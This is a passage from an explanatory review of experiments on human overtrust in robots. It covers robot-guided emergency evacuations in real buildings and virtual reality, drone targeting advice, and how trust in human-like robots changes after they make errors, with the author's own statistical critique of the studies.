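In the drone experiments, perceived intelligence and influence did not rise together, as they should if a human-like body increases reliance by making a machine seem more competent. In the laboratory, students rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but it had no detectable extra influence on them. Online, the talking humanoid had slightly more influence than the text box, but people didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent.

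Within each experiment, though, people who thought the robot more intelligent gave way to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed their answers because they believed in its competence and not just to conform. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own (3.78 versus 2.85 out of 5). But people gave these ratings after completing the twelve sites. Someone who has just let a robot overrule them on matters of life and death has a motive to believe it was intelligent, so giving way to the robot could have led people to rate it more highly.

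The mismatch in the laboratory may also be due to the size of the experiment. If rated intelligence affected reversals as strongly as the differences between students suggest, the robot's extra 0.23 points would have produced only about five more reversals per hundred disagreements, which the experiment could easily have missed.

If conversation adds something other than apparent intelligence, changes in confidence suggest it may be more like the pressure of disagreeing with somebody than respect for an expert. Online participants who kept their answer lost an average of 10.6 points of confidence when the humanoid had disagreed and 7.1 when the text box had. Those who changed their answer gained only 2.6 points with the humanoid, compared with 6.8 with the text box. So the humanoid made disagreement less comfortable without making changing one's answer more reassuring, although Holbrook and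 colleagues had expected it to be more reassuring than the text box.

These findings suggest that a body matters when it seems to suit the job. A camera seems at least as suited as a head to remembering marks on photographs, so a human shape had little to add. A humanoid that advised on whether a stranger was lying might gain much more from having eyes and a face. Holbrook and colleagues recruited students and members of the public rather than military personnel, and the task did not resemble how armed forces identify targets, so the reversal rates can't be applied to real operators.

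The task also involved no physical work. The robot gave opinions about pictures, which a screen can do just as well, whereas a robot must be physically present to lead people out of a burning building.

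## Following robots in emergencies

Evacuation is a good test of overtrust in robots because following a robot that is wrong can kill a person in a fire, and a lit sign above a door often shows the right way out.

People's habits when leaving buildings also give researchers a baseline for judging a robot's influence. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* describes an exercise in which volunteers had to leave an Ikea store as quickly as possible. They preferred the front of the store to nearby closed exit doors, although an open door with a view of the outdoors could attract them at any distance. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) reports that, contrary to common belief, people in emergencies also tend to form calm crowds and follow them. A robot has to overcome these habits if it sends people to an unfamiliar exit or away from everybody else.

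### The Georgia Tech fire alarm

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reports the best-known experiment, which used a real building and a real robot. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes what happened to each volunteer.

A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room. It guided half of them well, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and travelled in circles before reaching the right one. Each volunteer then sat in the meeting room with the door closed while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

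When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white "arms" towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could follow the robot or leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette, then a graduate student, said the researchers had expected that they would need to prove the robot was trustworthy.

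The finding that all 26 people followed the robot leaves out four of the 30 participants, according to Ubergizmo (2016). The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and the other two never left the meeting room. The two who stayed didn't follow the robot, but they didn't choose the marked exit over it either. If they are counted, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot.

The sample is also too small to show that the robot's earlier mistakes had no effect. If a fifth of people who had seen it get lost would refuse to follow it, there would still be about a one in eighteen chance that all 13 people in that half of the experiment would follow it. The mistakes can't have put most people off, but they could have deterred some without the experiment detecting it.

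GTRI notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Much of this group's other work used screens. For example, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had people choose whether to use a robot's guidance through a virtual maze. The 2016 experiment therefore can't show whether smoke and an alarm make people more forgiving or whether people behave differently with a real robot in a real corridor.

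### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers then ran exploratory variations with 16 more volunteers. In some of these, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit.

News accounts give different numbers because some cover only the 26 people in the main experiment and others cover all 42 participants. Robinette gave R&D World the totals for all 42, and subtracting the main experiment's results from those totals gives the results for the variations.

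| | Everyone | Main experiment | Variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Waited beside the robot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left by the marked exit | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 16 |

The 11 out of 16 shouldn't be read as a rate, since it combines several situations with a handful of people in each. The most striking finding is that most people in the dark room did not leave safely the way they had come in. That group would include anyone who stood and waited for the robot, so the finding doesn't show that most people walked into the dark.

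The dark room matters because following the robot in the main experiment wasn't obviously a mistake. Trusting a machine that had just failed to find a meeting room looks unwise when a marked exit is available, but smoke filled the hallway that people had come in by, and the robot pointed away from it, towards an actual exit. A cautious person might have gone that way without any robot, but would have had no such reason to head for a dark room blocked by furniture.

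The researchers found that people trusted a robot too much, but their result isn't evidence about human likeness. The robot had two arm-like pointers but was not otherwise humanoid, and the researchers didn't compare it with a robot of any other shape. The result also makes the effect of a human shape harder to study, because if everybody follows a plain robot, a human shape can't make more people follow it.

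A larger experiment suggests that the high rate wasn't a fluke. For *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm while 112 people, some alone and some in groups, were taking part in what they thought was an ordinary robot experiment. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed it. (That percentage fits 101 people out of 106, so the calculation seems to leave out six.)

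### Building a virtual emergency

Testing whether people would follow a robot into obvious danger requires danger they can see, which is hard to stage in a real building. The robot has to navigate reliably, the emergency has to be convincing, an ethics board has to approve the experiment, and nobody can get hurt while fleeing. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) therefore moved the experiment into virtual reality. The work was a collaboration between Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Merced, and included Colin Holbrook, who also led the drone experiments.

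Holbrook, Holman and colleagues described the procedure in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023). They designed much of it to rule out particular objections.

Each participant first meets a physical robot in the laboratory, either a humanoid or a less human-like one. The robot explains that they will tour possible new campus buildings together and give feedback. The participant sits in a swivelling chair, wears a virtual reality headset, and walks by sliding their feet. The headset first shows a copy of the laboratory with the robot in the same place. The robot then leads the way to a virtual elevator.

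Nothing goes wrong in the first building. After a short tour, the robot tells the participant that they may go anywhere and use any visible exit at any time, and it follows them around for two minutes. Before leaving, the participant rates how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems, each on a seven-point scale. The robot then asks them to lead it out by whichever exit they like.

In the second building, the robot gets lost twice and acknowledges that it is confused. The participant rates it again. A few seconds later, there are gunshots and screams, and simulated students run past, one of whom dies in view. A window shatters. There are exits nearby and a large whiteboard to hide behind.

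For one group, the robot then announces an emergency, says it will power down, and does nothing more. For the other two groups, the robot, which is humanoid in one and less human-like in the other, asks the participant to follow it. It recommends hiding when the participant could escape, and finally tries to lead them to a distant exit close to the gunman, away from exits that other people have just fled through. Overtrust is measured by how far the participant goes along with the robot.

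### Towards the fire and the gunman

The main results appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, and news organisations reported them in December 2026. *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Insight, gives the most figures. About 300 students took part. The researchers added a fire, with the smell of smoke and warm air, and used their own recordings of screams and breaking glass for the shooting. As before, the robot took two wrong turns and said so.

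When the robot announced an emergency and told people to follow it, 59% passed a safe exit or hiding place and went towards the flames or gunfire. The rate was 69% for the humanoid and 49% for the other robot. When the robot shut down, everyone escaped or hid. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also gives the overall figure as nearly three in five. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, says that people followed humanoids significantly more.

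The news reports don't give the number of people who met each robot, which is needed to judge whether the difference of 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The overall figure of 59% is halfway between 49% and 69%, which suggests that the two groups were about equal in size. About 100 people met each guiding robot if the 300 students were divided evenly among the three groups in the 2023 design, or about 150 if the 300 didn't include the shutdown group.

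The table gives the odds ratio and a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the results in each case. With the humanoid, 69 people followed for every 31 who didn't, so the odds of following were 2.2 to 1. With the other robot, the odds were 0.96 to 1. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 2.3.

| People per robot (assumed) | Difference | 95% interval | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
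|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 7 to 33 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 4.1 |
| 150 | 20 points | 9 to 31 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.7 |

The interval excludes zero if each group had at least 45 people, so the difference is probably real. Its size is uncertain, though, and a difference of seven points would be much less striking than one of 33.

Being guided by a robot had a larger effect than the robot's human shape. Nobody went towards the danger without guidance, but 49% did when guided by a non-humanoid robot. A humanoid robot raised this to 69%, so about 49 of every 69 people who followed it would have followed the other robot too.

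The 2023 study used only one humanoid robot and one non-humanoid robot. Any two robots differ in many ways besides how human they look, such as their height, how they move, and how easy they are to see in a smoky corridor, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A study with four or five robots of each kind would settle this, and would not be very expensive in virtual reality.

The effect is surprisingly large given that, in Holbrook's online drone experiment, a talking humanoid had no more influence than a talking device without a face or limbs. Some of the gap may be chance, since the lower end of the interval is a modest effect. The difference in tasks may also matter, because the students needed someone to go with, while the drone operators needed an opinion about a photograph, for which a body is irrelevant.

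This study also bears directly on whether human likeness makes people follow a machine *when it is wrong*, which few of the experiments on faces and voices tested. But the robot always gave bad directions in the emergency, so the study can't rule out that the humanoid made people more likely to follow directions in general. The 20-point increase in following could only do harm here, because people made no mistakes on their own, but it could save lives in a building where smoke hid the exits and the robot knew the way.

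### Did anyone feel in danger?

One objection is that the students knew they were sitting in a chair, taking part in a simulation. They had agreed beforehand that it might include a life-threatening emergency. If they felt safe, they risked nothing by following the robot to see what would happen.

The researchers respond mainly by pointing to the group whose robot shut down. Everyone in that group headed for safety, so people evidently understood the situation and could find the exits or a hiding place. This rules out the possibility that the building was just confusing, but it doesn't prove that they were afraid. People playing a video game also run away from gunmen, because that is part of playing.

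Better evidence comes from *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, which compared virtual and physical versions of the same evacuation. In both, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although closer and familiar ones were available. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were very similar in both versions. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

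So virtual reality seems to work for simulating a fire alarm. But most people have sat through several fire alarms without seeing a fire, so participants may have been about equally unworried in the virtual and real versions. The comparison doesn't tell us whether someone who walks towards virtual gunfire would walk towards real gunfire, and that would be hard to find out. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues proposed dressing participants in suits that deliver electrical stimulation through 90 channels, so that a simulated injury would hurt. People would then have a real reason to avoid the gunman, though a much weaker one than death.

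If students didn't believe the gunfire was real, that would cast more doubt on the 59% figure than on the difference between the robots. Both groups heard the same gunfire in the same building, and it's not clear why students would find it less believable next to a humanoid robot.

### Obeying the experimenter

A second objection is that people followed the robot to do what they thought the experiment required, as participants generally do. In Robinette and Howard's early simulation, 15 volunteers used their own computers to escape from a burning shopping mall, and a robot guided them in six of the seven rounds. The robot often went past a nearby exit to reach a farther one, and most of the volunteers realised that this was part of the experiment. Every volunteer followed it at least twice, and five followed it all six times. Volunteers who realised the detour was deliberate may have followed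 the robot without trusting it.

The virtual-reality procedure makes it clearer than most do that participants don't have to follow the robot. They explore by themselves, are told that any exit will do, and practise choosing one, so they can't reasonably think that the software requires them to stay with the robot.

Students might still think that the researchers would like them to follow the robot. It introduces the study, teaches them to walk, tells them which button to press and shows them where to enter their ratings. By the time of the shooting, they have spent most of the session doing what it says, and "follow me" may sound like the next instruction. Inviting them to wander around for two minutes only partly undoes that. Replacing the robot in the emergency with flashing arrows on the wall could test this. If half of the students followed the arrows towards a gunman, the robot itself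 would explain little of their behaviour.

Obedience complicates the physical experiments differently. Participants did not know that an emergency was part of the plan, so they had less reason to think that anyone wanted them to go to the back exit. But they were in a university building, with researchers nearby whom they could expect to step in if the fire were real.

### The robot's official role

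GTRI suggests that the robot in the 2016 experiment became an "authority figure", which is plausible for a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". People ought to follow official guidance in a fire even when they don't see the reason for it, and they don't usually check how well a firefighter does unrelated tasks, such as finding meeting rooms, before following him.

Robinette and Howard had deliberately given one of their two simulated robots an official look, with red stripes like a fire engine and a fire department's logo. The other was a plain white cylinder with "EXIT" on its sides and an arrow on top. Volunteers rated both between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7 on questions about whether they looked and acted like trustworthy guides and whether people had followed them, so the logo made no visible difference. They rated firefighters at 6.9. But this is very weak evidence, because there were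 only 15 volunteers, all male students, and the white robot had "Emergency Evacuation Robot" written on its back, so both robots had an official role of some kind.

The campus study is more informative because its robot was a tour guide, and neither the building tour nor the request for feedback gave it any authority over fires or shootings. About half of the students followed even the less human-like version into danger. An official role may make people more likely to follow a robot, but many will follow one even if it has no such role.

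### Politeness

People may also find it rude to walk away from someone who is talking to them. Politeness was one interpretation of the experiment in which people threw books into the trash because a robot in the room asked them to. If people are more polite to things that look like people, that would explain why a humanoid has more influence than a plain machine.

Politeness could explain much of the result only if the students didn't take the danger seriously, since it is hard to believe that anyone would walk past an exit during a shooting to be polite. The two objections therefore support each other, which is a reason to run the experiment with the painful suits. It would also help to have the robot give its directions and then leave, because someone who follows out of politeness should feel free to go the other way once it is out of sight.

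### What the robot might know

The students may have been more sensible than they seem. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) suggest that people who follow a robot at the cost of their own safety might assume that it has knowledge. A robot that belongs to a building could be connected to its smoke detectors and cameras, and might pass an exit because there is a fire behind the door.

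Four of Robinette and Howard's volunteers said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit, and several suggested that it should explain why it wasn't using the nearest one. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) later tested explanations in a simulation where the robot went one way and a crowd of animated people went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. This fits the idea that people think about what the robot knows, since giving a reason suggests that it has some information.

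Participants on the virtual campus might also think that the robot, as a character in the simulation, has advance access to its events. The researchers anticipated this, so the robot tells people at the start that its software is separate from the program that chooses the buildings and events.

The robot doesn't mention cameras or alarms, though, and a robot that takes two wrong turns on the way to a classroom could still have a live feed of where the gunman is. But the sight of other people escaping through the nearby exits should have persuaded students not to follow it. To keep following, a student would have to believe that the robot knew something that outweighed what they could see, and that it was right to lead them towards the sound of shooting. A few may have believed that, but it seems strange that 69% would, and stranger that 20 percentage points of them would believe it only of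 a robot with a human shape.

Asking people afterwards what they thought the robot knew would help a little, although people who have just done something foolish will look for a good reason for it. In a stronger test, the robot would tell some participants in advance that it has no connection to the building's cameras or alarms. If far fewer of them followed it, that would suggest that people follow the robot largely because they believe it knows something they don't.

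### Wanting company

The researchers themselves favour a different explanation. According to 홍, they argue that severe stress narrows what people see and consider, and strengthens their instinct to stay close to others. That instinct becomes dangerous when someone treats a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

This proposal explains several things that the others don't. It predicts that a humanoid will attract more followers than a plain robot, because it makes better company. People could follow a robot for company without thinking it competent, so two mistakes by the robot needn't matter much. The proposal also explains why two people at Georgia Tech neither followed the robot nor left, but waited beside it.

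A wish for company may not explain why participants followed the robot, because they could have run after the other students in the simulated building, as people in emergencies tend to follow crowds. The explanation could still hold, since the other students were strangers who ran off, while the robot had spent the whole session with the participant and spoke to them directly. But it would then depend on familiarity and attention as much as on company. Researchers could test it by having one of the simulated students stop and say "come with us". If people then left the humanoid but not the plain robot, or the reverse, that would help show why they had followed each one.

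### Liking or competence

The human shape could have had its effect because students thought the humanoid more capable, or just because they liked it more. The reported evidence slightly favours liking. 홍 writes that participants who had felt favourably towards the robot were more likely to follow it into danger. The Korean phrase could also mean people who are fond of robots in general, in which case the finding would reflect the participants' attitudes and not this robot's appearance.

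In the virtual campus procedure, people rate the robot twice before the emergency, once after a pleasant tour and once after it has got lost. If these ratings do refer to the robot in front of them, their timing makes them better evidence than the ratings in the drone experiments, which people gave only afterwards.

Still, a link between liking and following could explain the difference between the two robots only if the students liked the humanoid much more than the other one. If they rated it one point higher on a seven-point scale, each extra point of liking would have to raise the chance of following by 20 percentage points to account for the whole effect. The news reports don't show how much the students liked each robot, or whether the difference in following shrinks among those who liked their robots equally.

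They also don't say whether the ratings of intelligence predicted following. The ratings may well have predicted it, because the halo effect would make ratings of liking and intelligence rise and fall together, whichever one leads people to follow. The robot's mistakes could help separate the two effects, since getting lost twice should lower ratings of intelligence more than ratings of liking, and the participants gave both before and after. If the people whose ratings of its intelligence fell most followed it as often as the rest, perceived competence would look like a poor explanation for following, at least when people are frightened.

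## What happens to trust when a human-like machine errs

During the Georgia Tech fire alarm, people followed a robot that had just got lost. Most machines make mistakes in calmer conditions, where people have time to think about what a mistake means. Suppose the bookkeeper discovers that her software has approved a child's birthday dinner as a business lunch. She will probably trust the software less whether or not it has a face, but a face could affect how much her trust falls.

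She might forgive it as she would a colleague, because everybody knows that people make mistakes, whereas many people expect a machine either to work or to be broken. Or she might punish it, because the face made her think it understood what a business lunch is, and the birthday dinner shows that it doesn't. Forgiveness is easiest to explain if a face lowers her expectations of accuracy, but punishment makes sense only if it raises them.

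### Advisers that get worse

The best-known evidence that people are more forgiving of human-like machines comes from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In three experiments, a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, which the researchers call trust resilience. Greater uncertainty made the effect larger. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

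The advice from these advisers really was getting worse, so well-calibrated trust would have fallen with it. The people who kept trusting the human-like advisers were moving towards overtrust. Resilient trust helps when a machine performs badly for a short time and then recovers. It would have helped the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review, who rejected useful automatic controllers.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a later replication of the 2016 work, casts doubt on the effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then again after seeing an adviser's recommendation and rating their trust. The advisers were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined somewhat differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for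 any of them.

If the researchers divided the words evenly, each adviser gave only six recommendations at each level of reliability. The difference between two-thirds right and half right would then be a single word, so people had little chance to notice the middle of the decline. The experiment suggests that making an adviser human-like doesn't reliably make trust in it more resilient, though it may do so in some cases.

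Forgiveness may also depend on the machine's rank. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, had 31 people play a simple air-traffic control game with an artificial teammate that was either human-like or machine-like and held a military rank above, equal to or below the player's. The researchers measured trust by whether players accepted the teammate's recommendations. Players trusted human-like subordinates more and blamed them less when a shared task failed. Perhaps people make allowances for low-ranking machines as they do for trainees, but 31 players are too few to settle it.

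### Liking a clumsy robot

People who forgive a machine's mistake could also come to like it more. In social psychology, the **pratfall effect** is the finding that a mistake can make a person more attractive, perhaps because somebody who never fails seems distant. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) tested whether the same is true of NAO, a small humanoid robot used in many of these studies.

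The humanoid robot NAO, controlled by a hidden researcher, interviewed 45 people, mostly students, and then gave them tasks with LEGO bricks. For 24 people it made no mistakes, and for the other 21 it made eight. For example, it cut people off after two and a half seconds, waited fifteen seconds before speaking, got stuck on the word "yellow", failed to grasp an object and told people to throw three blocks on the floor.

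| Average rating (1–5) | Faulty robot | Error-free robot | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Human likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.109 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.723 |

People liked the faulty robot more than the faultless one and rated the two about equally intelligent. But the difference in liking is only just significant, and it is one of three comparisons. The pratfall explanation fits the data badly because it implies that mistakes make the robot seem more human, and the faulty robot seemed, if anything, less human. People often laughed at its errors, such as repeating "yellow, yellow, yellow", so they may have liked it more just because it was funny.

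The experiment didn't measure trust, and participants didn't need the robot to be right about anything, although the study is often cited as evidence that people forgive robots. All the participants also met the same humanoid, so the results can't show whether they would have forgiven a less human-like machine less.

People can enjoy interacting with a robot that makes mistakes at a task and still think less of its abilities. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragni and others in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory. Participants enjoyed playing against the faulty robot more, but rated it less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, and performed worse themselves. In an experiment by Salem and others, a robot whose gestures didn't match its words seemed more human-like and likeable than one whose gestures did, and people again did worse at the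 task.

People may also give robots kind ratings partly out of politeness. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study with the humanoid assistant BERT2. The study suggested that people trust an expressive robot more even if it makes mistakes, and that some would lie to the robot to avoid hurting its feelings. Those people might also rate it generously on a questionnaire.

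### A robot that interrupts

The most detailed evidence for punishment comes from *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026). Krueger and de Visser worked on both this study and *Almost Human*, so they have now reported evidence on each side.

*An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, a paper from Drexel University, describes an experiment in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a motionless Pepper that used the same script without these signals. A hidden operator controlled both.

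Each man interacted with the robot three times. Each interaction began with four minutes of small talk, on topics such as travel or superpowers, followed by two joint decisions. In one, he imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and the robot then argued for an item he hadn't chosen. In the other, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking.

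The robot behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical reasons, interrupted the man and asked him to repeat himself. The researchers recorded brain activity with a forehead sensor that tracks blood oxygen, and measured oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, in saliva. They also asked about trust after each interaction and counted how often each man changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

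| When the robot began to err | Expressive robot | Motionless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Oxytocin | Rose | Rose |
| Activity in prefrontal regions used in social reasoning | Rose | No such pattern |
| Link between higher oxytocin and lower trust | Yes | No reliable link |
| Link between trust and later influence | Yes | No reliable link |

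The expressive robot's influence score fell 60%, from 0.25 to 0.10, despite its gestures and eye contact, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The title of another 2026 paper makes a similar point: *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*.

The rise in oxytocin surprised the researchers, who might have expected a bonding hormone to fall when a partner disappoints. They think it made the men more watchful. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), four of them write that people seem to treat a motionless robot's error as a malfunction and an animated robot's error as a breach of manners. In their exploratory analyses, two prefrontal regions worked more closely together when the expressive robot erred. Closer coordination predicted more oxytocin, which predicted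 less trust, which in turn predicted less influence.

### Did the expressive robot lose more trust?

Accounts of the study disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that it dropped sharply for both robots alike. Ayaz and colleagues, in the article with the headline about losing trust faster, write that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The paper's abstract concludes that expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but the specific evidence it gives is the stronger brain response and the link with oxytocin.

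A link between oxytocin and lost trust in one group doesn't show that the group lost more trust. Average trust could drop by two points in both groups, for example. In one group, the men with the most oxytocin might lose three points and those with the least lose one, while in the other the losses have nothing to do with oxytocin. Only the first group would show a link, but both would lose the same amount of trust on average. Judging by the published descriptions, the study is much better evidence for a difference in how people process an expressive robot's errors than for a greater loss of trust.

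Even the difference in processing is uncertain, because there were only about 25 men in each group. With one measurement per person, a correlation in a group that small has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the correlation were 0.5 with the expressive robot and zero with the motionless one, only the first would be significant, but the difference between them could still be due to chance.

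Every man in the main experiment also met the reliable robot first and the faulty one last, so tiredness or boredom could account for some of the changes. Topoglu and colleagues report further analyses in which the order varied and the measurements were better separated in time. These gave small effects in the same direction, which partly eases this concern. All the participants were young men, and all met the same model of robot.

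The fall in influence doesn't necessarily mean the men trusted the robot less, because illogical reasons should persuade fewer people even when their trust is unchanged. To tell which happened, researchers would have to make the robot give good arguments again after its mistakes. If the men still ignored it, their distrust would come from those earlier mistakes. Since nobody can be wrong about which painting they prefer, the study also can't show whether an expressive robot's errors make people better at rejecting wrong advice.

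### High expectations and firm ones

According to the punishment prediction, people lose more trust after an error if they expected more of the machine. That is true in a simple model of learning, but the loss also depends on how firmly they held the expectation. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Statisticians often describe a user's belief about a machine's reliability with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The user is treated as if she had already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, so she expects the machine to be right *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the time. Each new right answer adds one to *a*, and each wrong one adds one to *b*. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(4, 1) both mean that she expects 80% reliability, but the first is equivalent to having seen ten answers and the second to having seen five.

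Four users now watch a machine get one answer right and four wrong.

| Starting belief | Expected reliability before | Expected reliability after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 9/15 = 60% | 20 points |
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 6/15 = 40% | 10 points |
| Beta(4, 1) | 80% | 5/10 = 50% | 30 points |
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 80% | 1.8/6 = 30% | 50 points |

The user who starts at Beta(8, 2) loses twice as much trust as the one who starts at Beta(5, 5), but she still ends up trusting the machine more. A larger drop in trust ratings for a human-like machine therefore doesn't by itself show that people now trust it less than a plain machine. They may still trust it too much, so a designer needs to know the final level of trust as well as the size of the drop.

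Only the user in the last row, whose expectation carries the weight of a single past answer, ends up below the sceptic. A face might well produce an expectation like hers. It provides no evidence of past performance, so any expectation it raises probably carries little weight. A bookkeeper who has checked two hundred receipts has a much firmer belief. On this reasoning, a face should matter most on the first day, as Carter and colleagues' model also predicts.

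In the model, a mistake is evidence only about the machine's accuracy, but the Pepper study suggests that what people think the machine is trying to do matters too. Someone who takes an interruption as rudeness may also revise her opinion of the machine's aims, and then discount even its good answers.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* gives some support to the idea that apparent intentions matter. Participants followed a virtual human or a robotic partner that was supposed to warn them of danger, and then ran into a hazard. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people's view of its ability, goodwill and integrity recovered. When it explained that it had knowingly chosen the faster, riskier route, only their view of its ability recovered. But the results did not differ between the virtual human and the robotic partner. If human-like cues made people quicker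 to see bad intentions, the virtual human would probably have fared worse.

### Mistakes that people notice and mistakes they don't

All of this applies only to mistakes that people notice. Researchers divide robot errors into technical failures, such as dropping an object, and violations of social norms. *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* defines a social norm violation as a departure from the usual script of a social situation or the use of the wrong social signals. For example, a robot barman departs from the script if it takes an order and then asks for it again.

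Both kinds are usually easy to see. *Working with roubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* summarises six years of research in which a team annotated videos of 578 error situations in one collection and 600 in another. People moved their heads a lot, often smiled and sometimes froze when the error began. In Mirnig and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 21 people who met the faulty robot visibly reacted to its errors, and the other three mentioned them afterwards.

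People can easily miss a wrong answer when it is delivered fluently. If software approves a birthday dinner as a business expense in its usual pleasant voice, nothing in its manner alerts the bookkeeper to the mistake. *Should robots display what they hear?* notes, in discussing research methods, that people may treat behaviour that is technically an error as entirely appropriate. An error that people don't recognise doesn't reduce their trust in the machine, however high their expectations were.

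Suppose the software is right about 70 of 100 receipts and the bookkeeper notices only 10 of its 30 errors. She counts the other 20 as successes, so she thinks it was right 90 times. If she began at Beta(8, 2), she now expects it to be right 89% of the time. If she began at Beta(5, 5), she expects 86%. Had she noticed every error, the figures would have been 71% and 68%. The errors she missed raise her estimate by eighteen points, while her starting expectation, which a face might have influenced, now makes a difference of only three.

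A face could still do damage by making her less likely to look for errors. If she checks fewer receipts because the software seems capable, she finds fewer mistakes, which raises her trust.

Visible social mistakes can lead people to trust a system too little. Interrupting is annoying, but it is weak evidence of how well a system reads receipts, and a bookkeeper who marks the system down for bad manners may reject good advice. Meanwhile, she would keep trusting a polite system that is often wrong. The Pepper study can't show how much of the lost trust was due to manners, because the faulty robot was both rude and illogical. An experiment that varied the two separately, with one robot that interrupts but reasons well and another that is polite but wrong, would be much more useful to anyone designing an assistant.

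The older literature doesn't fill this gap. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, found that almost all the robot errors studied were technical failures and that only a few studies had looked at social ones. How people react when a robot drops a cup is a poor guide to how they respond to a confident wrong answer, because they may never discover that the answer is wrong.

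### Repeated use

When people do see the results, experience should reduce the differences between their starting expectations. In the beta model, the users with Beta(8, 2) and Beta(5, 5) start 30 points apart. If they watch the same answers, the gap shrinks to 20 points after five answers, 10 after twenty and 3 after ninety, however many are right. This fits Carter and colleagues' ship experiment, where the adviser's picture made no clear difference to students who got feedback on every ship.

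In the model, the order of the answers doesn't matter, because four failures followed by a success add up to the same total as a success followed by four failures. Order seems to matter to people, though. In the doctoral dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) had people work with a robot on four consecutive days and switched them between a reliable version and a faulty one. Those who started with the faulty robot reported more rapport once they switched to the reliable one, while those who started with the reliable robot showed less prefrontal activity when they switched to the faulty one.

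The second result could mean that a good start made people less watchful, which would be worrying when their job is to catch mistakes. It could also mean that they found the faulty robot less worth engaging with, since in the dissertation's other joint mental tasks prefrontal activity was higher with the reliable robot. Brain activity alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A count of the robot's errors that each group caught would help.

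Timing may also matter within a single conversation. Mirnig and colleagues describe a study by Gompei and Umemuro in which a robot's early slips of the tongue tended to make it seem less sincere, while later ones could make it seem more familiar. NAO's first three questions were always free of errors, so people had roughly a minute to form a good impression. They might have liked the robot less if it had made mistakes from the start.

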